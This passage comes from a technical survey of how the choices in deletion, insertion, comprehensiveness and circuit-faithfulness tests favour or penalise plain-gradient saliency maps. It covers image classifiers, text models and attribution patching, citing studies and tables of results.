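The deletion ranking changed a lot with the replacement value. The insertion ranking was much more stable, though Picard and colleagues attribute this to insertion working mostly on unfamiliar images whatever the replacement. On a vision transformer, with nine replacements, the deletion ranking was as unstable as on the ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet50.

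Picard and colleagues present the rankings as charts and don't discuss where the plain gradient ranks under each replacement, so their text doesn't show whether noise favours it. Their linear theory doesn't show this either, because it covers added noise and not replacement. When Muzellec and colleagues used noise as the replacement, RISE slightly beat the plain gradient on deletion.

Part of the instability may come from replacements that aren't neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images consisting only of a replacement, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. Replacing a pixel can therefore add evidence for some class as well as remove evidence.

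### Noise against blur

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) reports a smaller experiment that does show how the plain gradient ranks. It compares the gradient with LRP and KernelSHAP on MNIST, FashionMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. The areas exceed 1 because each deletion step counts as one unit of width.

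| Method | MNIST, noise | MNIST, blur | PneumoniaMNIST, noise | ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 | 23.28 | 124.93 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 | 21.31 | 129.61 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | 22.06 | 128.72 |

With uniform noise as the replacement, the plain gradient came first on MNIST, ImageNet and FashionMNIST, and last on PneumoniaMNIST. Switching from noise to blur on MNIST put LRP first.

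The linear analysis suggests a reason, though Wickstrøm and colleagues didn't test it. Uniform noise averages mid-grey, which is equally far from black and white. On a black-and-white digit, the expected size of the effect of replacing a pixel is therefore proportional to its absolute gradient, even in the background. The basic form of LRP scores black pixels as zero, as does KernelSHAP if its own replacement value is black, so neither can identify the background pixels that matter once noise brightens them. Blur leaves most of the background black, so if a gradient map ranks background pixels highly, its early removals change little. Chest X-rays are mostly shades of grey, which noise changes by unequal amounts, and that may be why the gradient lost its lead there.

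After surveying the literature, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose noise replacement with no normalisation of the maps as the typical setting. They ranked the methods under 18 combinations of settings per dataset: three replacements (uniform noise, normal noise and blur), three step sizes, and maps with and without normalisation. Averaged over these combinations, the plain gradient came last on all four datasets. The overall margin was small, with an average place of about 2.2 out of three for the gradient and 1.9 for each of the other two methods, and a different list of settings would give a different average. But a paper that used only the typical setting would have ranked the gradient first on three of the four datasets.

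### Removing pixels in both orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, trace much of the disagreement to how harsh the replacement is. They run the deletion test, which removes the most influential features first, and also remove features in the opposite order, which should keep the output high for as long as possible. With the same replacement, this second order produces the same images as insertion, in reverse.

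Let $D$ be the area under the curve for the first order, $L$ the area for the second, and $R$ the average area for a random order. A map's improvement over random is $R - D$ in the first case and $L - R$ in the second. If the output is a probability, the first can't exceed $R$ and the second can't exceed $1 - R$. With a harsh replacement that gives $R = 0.1$, even a perfect map can improve on random deletion by only 0.1, so small accidents can decide the deletion ranking, while the other order has plenty of room to separate the methods. With a mild replacement it is the other way round. The *symmetric relevance gain* adds the two improvements:

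$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - D) + (L - R) = L - D$$

The random baseline cancels, and a random map scores zero on average.

Blücher and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 setups, combining four patch sizes, two differently trained ResNet50 networks and five replacements: the dataset's mean colour, a colour from the photograph, patches of other training images, and inpainting by either a simple algorithm or a diffusion model. Removing the most influential features first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least influential first produced 23. The symmetric gain produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the setups was 0.0110 for improvement over random when the most influential features were removed first, and 0.0005 for the symmetric gain.

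Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods on a ResNet50, and found the symmetric gain as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think their result differs from that of Blücher and colleagues because the earlier test left out replacements that remove a lot of information. That may be only part of the reason, because the earlier test did include patches from other training images, which made the network's confidence drop steeply. Picard and colleagues also compared about twice as many methods, which gives methods with adjacent ranks more chances to swap places. And they measured logits, which have no fixed range, so the argument about how much room each order has doesn't apply directly.

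Even for a linear model, the symmetric gain doesn't fully remove the dependence on the replacement value. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ at $(0.2, 2, 1)$, we sum the outputs after each step. With zeros as the replacement, $L - D$ is 8.0 for gradient-times-input and 5.2 for the signed gradient. If each feature is instead replaced with its original value minus one, the signed gradient gets 10.0 and gradient-times-input 6.0. Subtracting one order's total from the other's corrects for a replacement that lowers the outputs equally for every map, but not for one that changes which features have the largest effect.

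The two groups also disagree about inpainting. Blücher and colleagues consider the diffusion model the most reliable replacement, because the network keeps recognising the original class for longest. Picard and colleagues object with the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow, and the evidence is still there. (They propose a model-specific replacement image instead.)

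### Three methods that kept their order

Møller and colleagues checked whether the replacement value affected their benchmark and found that three methods kept their order on ConvNeXt. The first three columns below come from that check, which used the same replacement value for both insertion and deletion. The last column comes from their main benchmark on the same network. All scores are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

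| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur | Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

This is a weak test of stability because the methods' scores are so far apart. Under noise, RISE leads Integrated Gradients by 0.128, so only a large shift would reverse their order. In the main benchmark, four of the nine methods are within 0.021 of each other on this network. Integrated Gradients' score changed by 0.053 between noise and zeros, and a shift of that size could easily reorder the four. The test also left out the plain gradient, and Ra-NEM had trained on all three replacements.

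The order doesn't hold in the last column either, where Integrated Gradients beats RISE. This column uses the same deletion replacement as the all-zeros column, but starts insertion from a blurred image instead of a black one. If nothing else differed between the runs, that change raised Integrated Gradients' score by 0.141 and lowered RISE's by 0.014.

Blücher and colleagues give a better idea of how much a matching replacement raises the score. They computed Shapley values with several replacements and evaluated them all with simple inpainting. Shapley values computed with the same inpainting scored 0.47 on the symmetric gain, while those computed with the mean colour, the worst mismatch, scored 0.40. LRP scored 0.35, the plain gradient 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. The worst mismatch therefore lowered the score by 0.07, which is more than three times the gap between the plain gradient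 and Integrated Gradients but not enough to put Shapley values below LRP.

### Signed or absolute gradients

Painting a pixel black can only darken it, and painting it white can only brighten it. For a pixel with value $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and gradient $g_i$, black lowers the class score by approximately $g_i x_i$ and white by approximately $g_i (x_i - 1)$. A black-deletion test should therefore remove pixels with positive gradients first, and a white-deletion test should start with those that have negative gradients.

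In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) compared absolute gradients with gradients of only one sign on six combinations of network and dataset, using CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They plotted the share of test images that kept their predicted class as pixels were replaced with black or white, and took the area under the curve. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, black replacement gave an area of 0.23 with absolute gradients and 0.11 with only the positive ones. White replacement gave 0.22 with absolute gradients and 0.12 with only the negative ones. Using only one sign lowered the area on all six combinations, by 0.07 to 0.12 for black and 0.05 to 0.10 for white.

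The improved maps use the same derivatives as the absolute map and leave out half of the information, but they score better because their sign suits the replacement colour. Many benchmarks replace deleted pixels with black and rank pixels by absolute gradient, which gives the plain gradient a worse score than the same derivatives could get if their sign were used.

With inpainting as the replacement, a pixel may become brighter or darker, so the sign is a much poorer guide. Blücher and colleagues found that taking absolute values raised gradient-times-input from 0.05 to 0.19 in this test. Their plain gradient was already absolute, at 0.25, so its lead over gradient-times-input shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06 when both maps get the same treatment. Integrated Gradients rose only from 0.23 to 0.24, but this cut the plain gradient's lead over it from 0.02 to a negligible 0.01. Blücher and colleagues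 call it surprising that the plain gradient beat Integrated Gradients at all.

### Pixels or patches

The 40 setups of Blücher and colleagues divided each photograph into between 25 and 5,000 patches. On a 224 × 224 image, that means anything from squares about 45 pixels wide down to clusters of about ten pixels. They then asked which setting best predicted how closely a ranking agreed with the most common one:

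| Setting | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Replacement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The figures are correlations, and sorting the setups at random typically gives values about 0.16 above or below zero. Patch size matters at least as much as the replacement. The comparison favors the replacement, because the five kinds of replacement have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues used the order that gave the highest correlation.

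Large patches should help a noisy map. A patch's score is the average of its pixels' scores, and if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging 2,000 pixels reduces it by a factor of about 45. Blücher and colleagues suspect that this averaging gives the plain gradient a clear signal, and add that its good result also holds with many small patches. In signed maps, however, positive and negative scores in the same patch cancel, which probably explains some of gradient-times-input's gain from absolute values.

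The effect of a replacement also depends on patch size and on how the network was trained. Smaller patches made the mean colour more disruptive and inpainting less so, since a narrow gap is easy to fill from its surroundings. One of the two ResNet50 networks still confidently predicted the right class when mean-coloured patches covered much of the photograph. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to heavy image augmentation during training, which taught the network to ignore blank patches. A mean-colour deletion test therefore disrupts this network much less than the other ResNet50.

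### Number of steps

Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the settings that most favoured a chosen method over the other two. Two of the combinations they found for MNIST appear to differ from the original experiment only in the number of steps. The table gives each score followed by the average height of the curve, which is the score divided by the number of intervals between points.

| Pixels per step | Points on the curve | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP | LRP |
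|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 14 | 9.72 (0.75) | 11.53 (0.89) | 12.07 (0.93) |
| 28 | 28 | 20.23 (0.75) | 23.94 (0.89) | 25.19 (0.93) |
| 14 | 56 | 41.57 (0.76) | 49.25 (0.90) | 51.41 (0.93) |

The step sizes in the first and last rows are inferred from the scores. A curve with 28 points and a maximum height of 1 can't have an area of 51, so the last row must have 56 points. The first row's score is likewise consistent with 14 points.

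The average heights barely change and the order stays the same, but the plain gradient's lead over LRP grows from 2.35 to 9.84 just because the curve has four times as many points. The search had picked the last row as the setting most favourable to the gradient, although the gradient did no better there. Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the setting that gave the gradient its lowest score, regardless of how the other methods scored. This lowered its score from 20.23 to 6.80, and taking fewer steps would account for most of that fall. Dividing each area by its width, as the usual deletion score does, removes this effect.

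The result covers only moderate steps on small images. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that removing one pixel at a time can produce adversarial effects, so steps that small could behave differently. Very large steps hide the order of the pixels inside each step.

### Logit, probability or predicted class

The studies in this section measure different things. Picard et al. use the logit, Blücher et al. and Møller et al. use the probability, and Llorente et al. count unchanged predictions. None of them varies only the measure, so it's unclear how much this choice affects a real ranking.

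A toy example with two classes shows that it can reverse one. Suppose map A and map B each choose a patch to remove first:

| | Class logit | Rival's logit | Class probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 4 | 0.98 | Class |
| After removing A's patch | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | Class |
| After removing B's patch | 7 | 8 | 0.27 | Rival |

A's patch raised the scores of both the class and its rival, so removing it lowers the class logit by 3 but doesn't change the probability. B's patch mainly kept the rival's score low. A is the better map when measured by logits, and B is better on either of the other measures. A plain gradient computed from the class logit contains no information about the rival, so we expect it to find patches like A's more readily than patches like B's. That should help it when the test also uses logits.

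### Favouring a method by accident

Wang and Wang point out in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that insertion and deletion tests are commonly the decisive evidence for a new attribution method. The inventor of the method therefore often picks the test settings. Some researchers openly adapt to the test. In *BEE*, for example, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues search over replacement values to fit each explanation to the metric in use. Inventors can also pick settings that favor their method without intending to.

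Suppose a new method replaces removed pixels with blurred ones. The author already has the blurring code and reuses it in the test, which favors the method because the replacements match. The author keeps the signed map because the new method produces signed scores, and copies the patch size from an earlier paper on a similar method. The author looks for problems only if the first results look bad, then finds that black pixels create strange images and switches to a gentler replacement. Each decision is easy to defend, and most have a precedent in the literature.

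Trying different settings until one's own method wins is enough to create a strong bias. If two methods are equally good and each setting independently has an even chance of favouring either one, an author who tries up to three settings and stops at the first win will report a win seven times out of eight. Real settings aren't independent, so the true figure would usually be lower.

How much an author can change the ranking by choosing settings depends on the data. On PneumoniaMNIST, Wickstrøm and colleagues found settings that put each of their three methods first. On ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, though its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45, partly because the scores had shrunk.

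This kind of bias probably works mostly against the plain gradient, which is usually the older method in the comparison and run with default settings. Few authors have a reason to check whether positive gradients would score better when pixels are replaced with black.

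## Does the same thing happen with language models?

The same thing happens only sometimes with language models. When a test deletes words, the plain gradient usually beats a random ranking but seldom comes first. Its best result on text comes from an experiment in which researchers planted the answer themselves, so the test needed no perturbation. Gradient estimates do very well on tests that replace the activity of components inside the model, but those estimates also account for how much each component's activity changes, which a plain gradient ignores.

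### One word, hundreds of derivatives

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its *embedding*. Since we can't differentiate a score with respect to a word, we differentiate it with respect to the embedding. In the base version of BERT, a widely used text model, an embedding has 768 numbers, so each token gets 768 derivatives. To rank the tokens, we have to reduce each token's derivatives to a single number.

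Researchers have scored token $i$ using $g_i$, the gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$. They have used the gradient's L2 norm, $\|g_i\|_2$; its L1 norm, $\|g_i\|_1$; the average of its entries; and the dot product $g_i \cdot e_i$, which is gradient-times-input for text. The two norms correspond to the absolute gradient of a pixel.

The Taylor argument for small noise still applies to embeddings, and it favours ranking tokens by the length of the gradient. But a slightly altered embedding doesn't correspond to any word. A person editing text can delete a token or swap it for another, and either is a large change.

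If a test replaces token $i$ with a mask symbol whose embedding is $b$, the predicted fall in output is

$$g_i \cdot (e_i - b) = \|g_i\|_2 \, \|e_i - b\|_2 \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the direction of the change. A pixel can only get brighter or darker, so the absolute gradient loses nothing but a sign. With embeddings the norm loses the whole angle, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Even if every token were equally far from the mask, differences in angle could reorder them.

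Suppose tokens A and B have embeddings $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the output is three times A's first number plus B's first number. The gradient norms are 3 for A and 1 for B. Both embeddings are the same distance from zero, but zeroing A changes nothing, while zeroing B lowers the output by 1. The dot products of gradient and embedding, 0 for A and 1 for B, equal these drops in output.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

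The usual tests for text are comprehensiveness, which removes a map's top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, which keeps only those. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class on text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

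Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For maps with continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The table gives their results for the five datasets where the model used BERT, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it.

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | Attention | Random |
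|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

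The gradient beats attention weights and the random baseline on comprehensiveness every time, but on sufficiency it is slightly worse than random on FEVER and CoS-E. LIME beats the gradient on both measures on all five datasets, often by a lot. LIME has an advantage here because it perturbs inputs by removing words, as the metrics do. The plain gradient also lagged in the text experiments by Hase and colleagues.

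Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods, including the plain gradient and gradient-times-input, on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They ran deletion and insertion on three classification datasets and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. Because they counted flips, a high area under the curve is good for deletion and a low one is good for insertion, the reverse of the usual directions. They also tested Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect.

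| Method | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

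On insertion with Mistral, the plain gradient has the best average score of all the methods tested, though only by about 0.003. On deletion, it scores much closer to random than to the best methods. With images, it did better on deletion than on insertion, perhaps because deleting scattered words is less disruptive than blacking out scattered pixels.

The two gradient maps get surprisingly similar scores, given that one is supposed to be a norm and the other a dot product. Huang and Chan computed both with the default settings of the software library Inseq. If those defaults reduce both vectors with a norm, the second map isn't the dot product, and the table provides little evidence about which reduction is better.

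### Scores that decide how much text survives

Deleting words produces odd text, so Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of the two metrics in 2024. They scale each token's attribution score $s_i$ to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) does the same with probability $1 - s_i$. Both metrics then measure how far the model's distribution over next words has moved, relative to an input of all zeros.

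Huang and Chan noticed that this lets the map decide how much text survives. The expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is just the sum of the scores, so a map with generally high scores keeps more of the text and the model's output changes less. They measured this on film reviews from IMDb with Llama:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
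| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. The random map comfortably beats the plain gradient simply because it keeps about four times as many words. The evidence is weaker for Soft-NC, where the random map removes about four times as many words as the gradient. That should help it, but it scores 0.005 against the gradient's 0.006.

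Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

The ranking changes a lot. On IMDb, random scores drop from second place to last on both Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing rises from last to first on one model and second on the other. The plain gradient beats random but falls from joint fourth to sixth on one model and seventh on the other, among the eight methods in the original comparison. It does better over all five datasets, with an average soft sufficiency within 0.005 of the best method's on both models. On corrected soft comprehensiveness, it is joint third of nine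 on one model and last on the other, slightly below random.

The correction equalises how many words are kept, but the scale of a map's scores still matters. For example, one map might score two tokens 0.1 and 0.4, and a second map might double both scores. At a target of 0.5, the first map keeps the tokens with probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65, and the second with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The second map is more selective, even though both maps rank the tokens in the same order and have the same ratio between scores. Huang and Chan intend the metric to reward scores that work well as probabilities, but plain gradients were not designed for that purpose.

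### Planted shortcuts

All these tests alter the text, so we can't tell whether a low score reflects the map or the alteration. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which words a model would rely on.

They took three datasets (short film reviews from SST2, longer ones from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity) and added examples containing made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label.

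Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on test examples where only the shortcut gave the right label. Models trained on the original data should do no better than chance on those examples, and Bastings and colleagues used this to check that the shortcut was necessary.

They then measured the share of planted tokens that ranked in the top one or two of each map, depending on the length of the shortcut. The table averages this share over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older kind of text network that reads tokens in sequence.

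| Map | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average of entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm finds nearly all of the planted tokens, while gradient-times-input misses more than half. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input does better than the norm. For the two-token shortcuts, the norm scores close to 0.5 on the LSTM, as it would if it usually found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip past layers, make its gradients less noisy.

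The BERT result is strong evidence that plain gradients can find what a model relies on, and out-of-distribution inputs can't explain it because the evaluation never perturbs the text. The result also makes sense because gradients measure sensitivity. Swapping one planted token for its opposite flips the label, so the output should respond strongly to changes in that token's embedding. The dot product instead estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word. Using the mask symbol rather than the zero vector as the reference raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.44 to 0.65.

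The choice of reduction matters more here than many differences between methods. Averaging the 768 entries lets positive and negative derivatives cancel, and on BERT this cut the gradient's score from 0.98 to 0.42. Bastings and colleagues point to a paper that used the average and found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time, a result that could suggest gradients don't work on text.

However, made-up tokens are easy to detect, and models may respond to them unusually strongly. The experiment doesn't show whether the norm would reveal a subtler shortcut, such as relying on tone. Bastings and colleagues recommend rerunning their protocol for each new model and task.

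### A preference for certain positions

In a different kind of control, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025, *Explanation Bias is a Product*) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens (for example, only full stops and commas) with random labels. They recorded which position each map ranked first across 1,000 test sequences and ten training runs. Because the data had no pattern, they expected each position to rank first equally often.

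The plain gradient didn't spread its scores evenly. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sequences of full stops and commas, the gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the input. On ModernBERT, the gradient heavily favoured the first token. The gradient had the strongest position preference of six methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its preference for particular tokens, regardless of position, was less consistent.

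Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't detect any of this. Both were zero to two decimal places for the plain gradient and close to zero for most other methods. The models had learned nothing useful, so removing a token hardly affected their predictions.

But an uneven gradient map can be correct, because a network trained on random labels can still respond more to its first token than to its tenth. Kamp and colleagues argue that at least some of the preference must come from the methods, since they give different results for the same trained model. That's true, but methods that measure different things can give different results without any of them being wrong.

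The preference also did not carry over to a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to detect statements about causes, using groups of three sentences in every possible order, and both models learned this almost perfectly. The researchers found some preference for later sentences in BERT, but the plain gradient no longer stood out. The task was a coarser test because it had only three positions.

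### Gradients as a shortcut for ablation

Researchers also use gradients to search a language model for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. A standard example task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Activation patching* tests whether a component matters by replacing its activity on one prompt with its activity on a similar prompt with a different answer. This is exact but slow, since every component needs its own run.

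*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $M$ be the output under study (often the difference between two answers' logits), $a$ the component's activity, and $a + \delta$ its activity on the other prompt:

$$\underbrace{M(a + \delta) - M(a)}_{\text{activation patching}} \approx \underbrace{\nabla_a M \cdot \delta}_{\text{attribution patching}}$$

This is the Taylor approximation again, and it fails for familiar reasons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimate with the exact effect on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full spread of effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by the estimate. The leading error is the next term of the Taylor series,

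$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Adding this term moved the head up to 12th. The correction usually helped, but on one task with very large changes it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and Zhang and Wang had to split the change into smaller steps.

### Grading circuits

To grade a circuit, researchers *ablate* everything outside it, meaning that they replace the activity of those parts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, turn that into a score:

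$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues compute this for circuits of ten sizes and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, so an area of zero is best.

The table shows part of their results. The last column shows how well each method's scores separate the true connections from the rest in a model they trained to contain a known circuit. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

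| Method for scoring connections | Name completion, GPT-2 | Name completion, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching (exact) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, other prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean activity | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
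| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

On Qwen-2.5, the gradient estimate scores better than the exact effects it approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and the exact method measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, while the test removes many together.

Which method does best also depends on the ablation used in the test, which always replaces activity with activity from the other prompt. On GPT-2, attribution patching with the same replacement scores 0.03, better than the 0.29 for the version that uses each component's mean activity. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the method matches the test. But on the model with a known circuit, the mean version does slightly better. This is only one small model, but the result suggests that some of the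 advantage on GPT-2 comes from the match rather than from finding the right connections.

The same kind of mismatch may explain a disagreement about a modified gradient called GIM. Removing one token can shift a model's attention to other tokens, which can hide the effect of the removal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing several things together, and evaluates GIM both on circuits and as an input attribution method. Zhang and Wang instead graded GIM on how well it estimated the effect of each component alone, and it did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

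### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of ablation affects the score. The researchers tested a published circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues scored it in other reasonable ways, ablating connections instead of whole components, using activity from another prompt instead of an average, and ablating at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a much higher score than calculating one percentage from the averages.

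Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input therefore changes nothing, so by that test it isn't part of the circuit. It does count as part of the circuit when its activity is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

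An earlier study tested three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods were based on replacing activations with ones from other inputs. All three seemed to make mistakes. When the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as the methods, and scores were assigned to connections, all three recovered it perfectly, including one based on gradients. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a correct circuit.

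### Where the parallel stops

With both attribution patching and input saliency, researchers compute a gradient and then test it by making a large change. But attribution patching multiplies the gradient by $\delta$, the change the test makes, so it corresponds to gradient-times-input with the right replacement value, not to the plain gradient. Its good scores on MIB are therefore no evidence that gradients alone predict the effects of ablations.

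Each component also has a definite right answer, because activation patching can measure the effect that the gradient estimates. An input saliency map has no such answer until someone chooses a replacement value. Patching with activations from another prompt uses values that the component really produces, unlike a blacked-out pixel or a zeroed embedding, although many such values together may still form an unusual combination.

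A closer parallel to plain saliency would rank components by the length of $\nabla_a M$ and ignore $\delta$. Mueller and colleagues didn't test this, and the formula gives little reason to expect it to do well, because if a component behaves identically on both prompts, $\delta$ is zero and patching it has no effect, however large its gradient is.

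## Is a metric that favours gradients biased, or is it answering a different question?

Whether a metric that favours gradients is biased depends on what people conclude from the score. If a test adds a little noise to each feature and we conclude that the output is more sensitive to some features than others, the plain gradient's top score is justified. Reporting the same result as general faithfulness is misleading, because a reader may want to know what would happen without a feature, or why a bank refused a loan. Some tests also favour gradients for reasons unrelated to any of these questions, such as the sign or scale of the map.

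### In defence of the gradient

Suppose a loan applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would improve their chances. The derivative of the model's output with respect to income measures this directly, so a test based on that question should favour gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues add in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some of the most popular alternatives can be useless for answering such a question.

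Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over a distribution $\mu$ of reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score the method would give that feature's function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

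Two models with a single feature show the problem. Let $A(x) = x$ and $B(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, and explain both at $x = 1$ with the reference 0. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in each model. But the slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 increases $A$ to 1.1 and reduces $B$ to 0.88. You can't tell from the score which will happen, but you can from the gradient. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because if such a model uses only one of them, that feature's score is again the output minus its average over the references.

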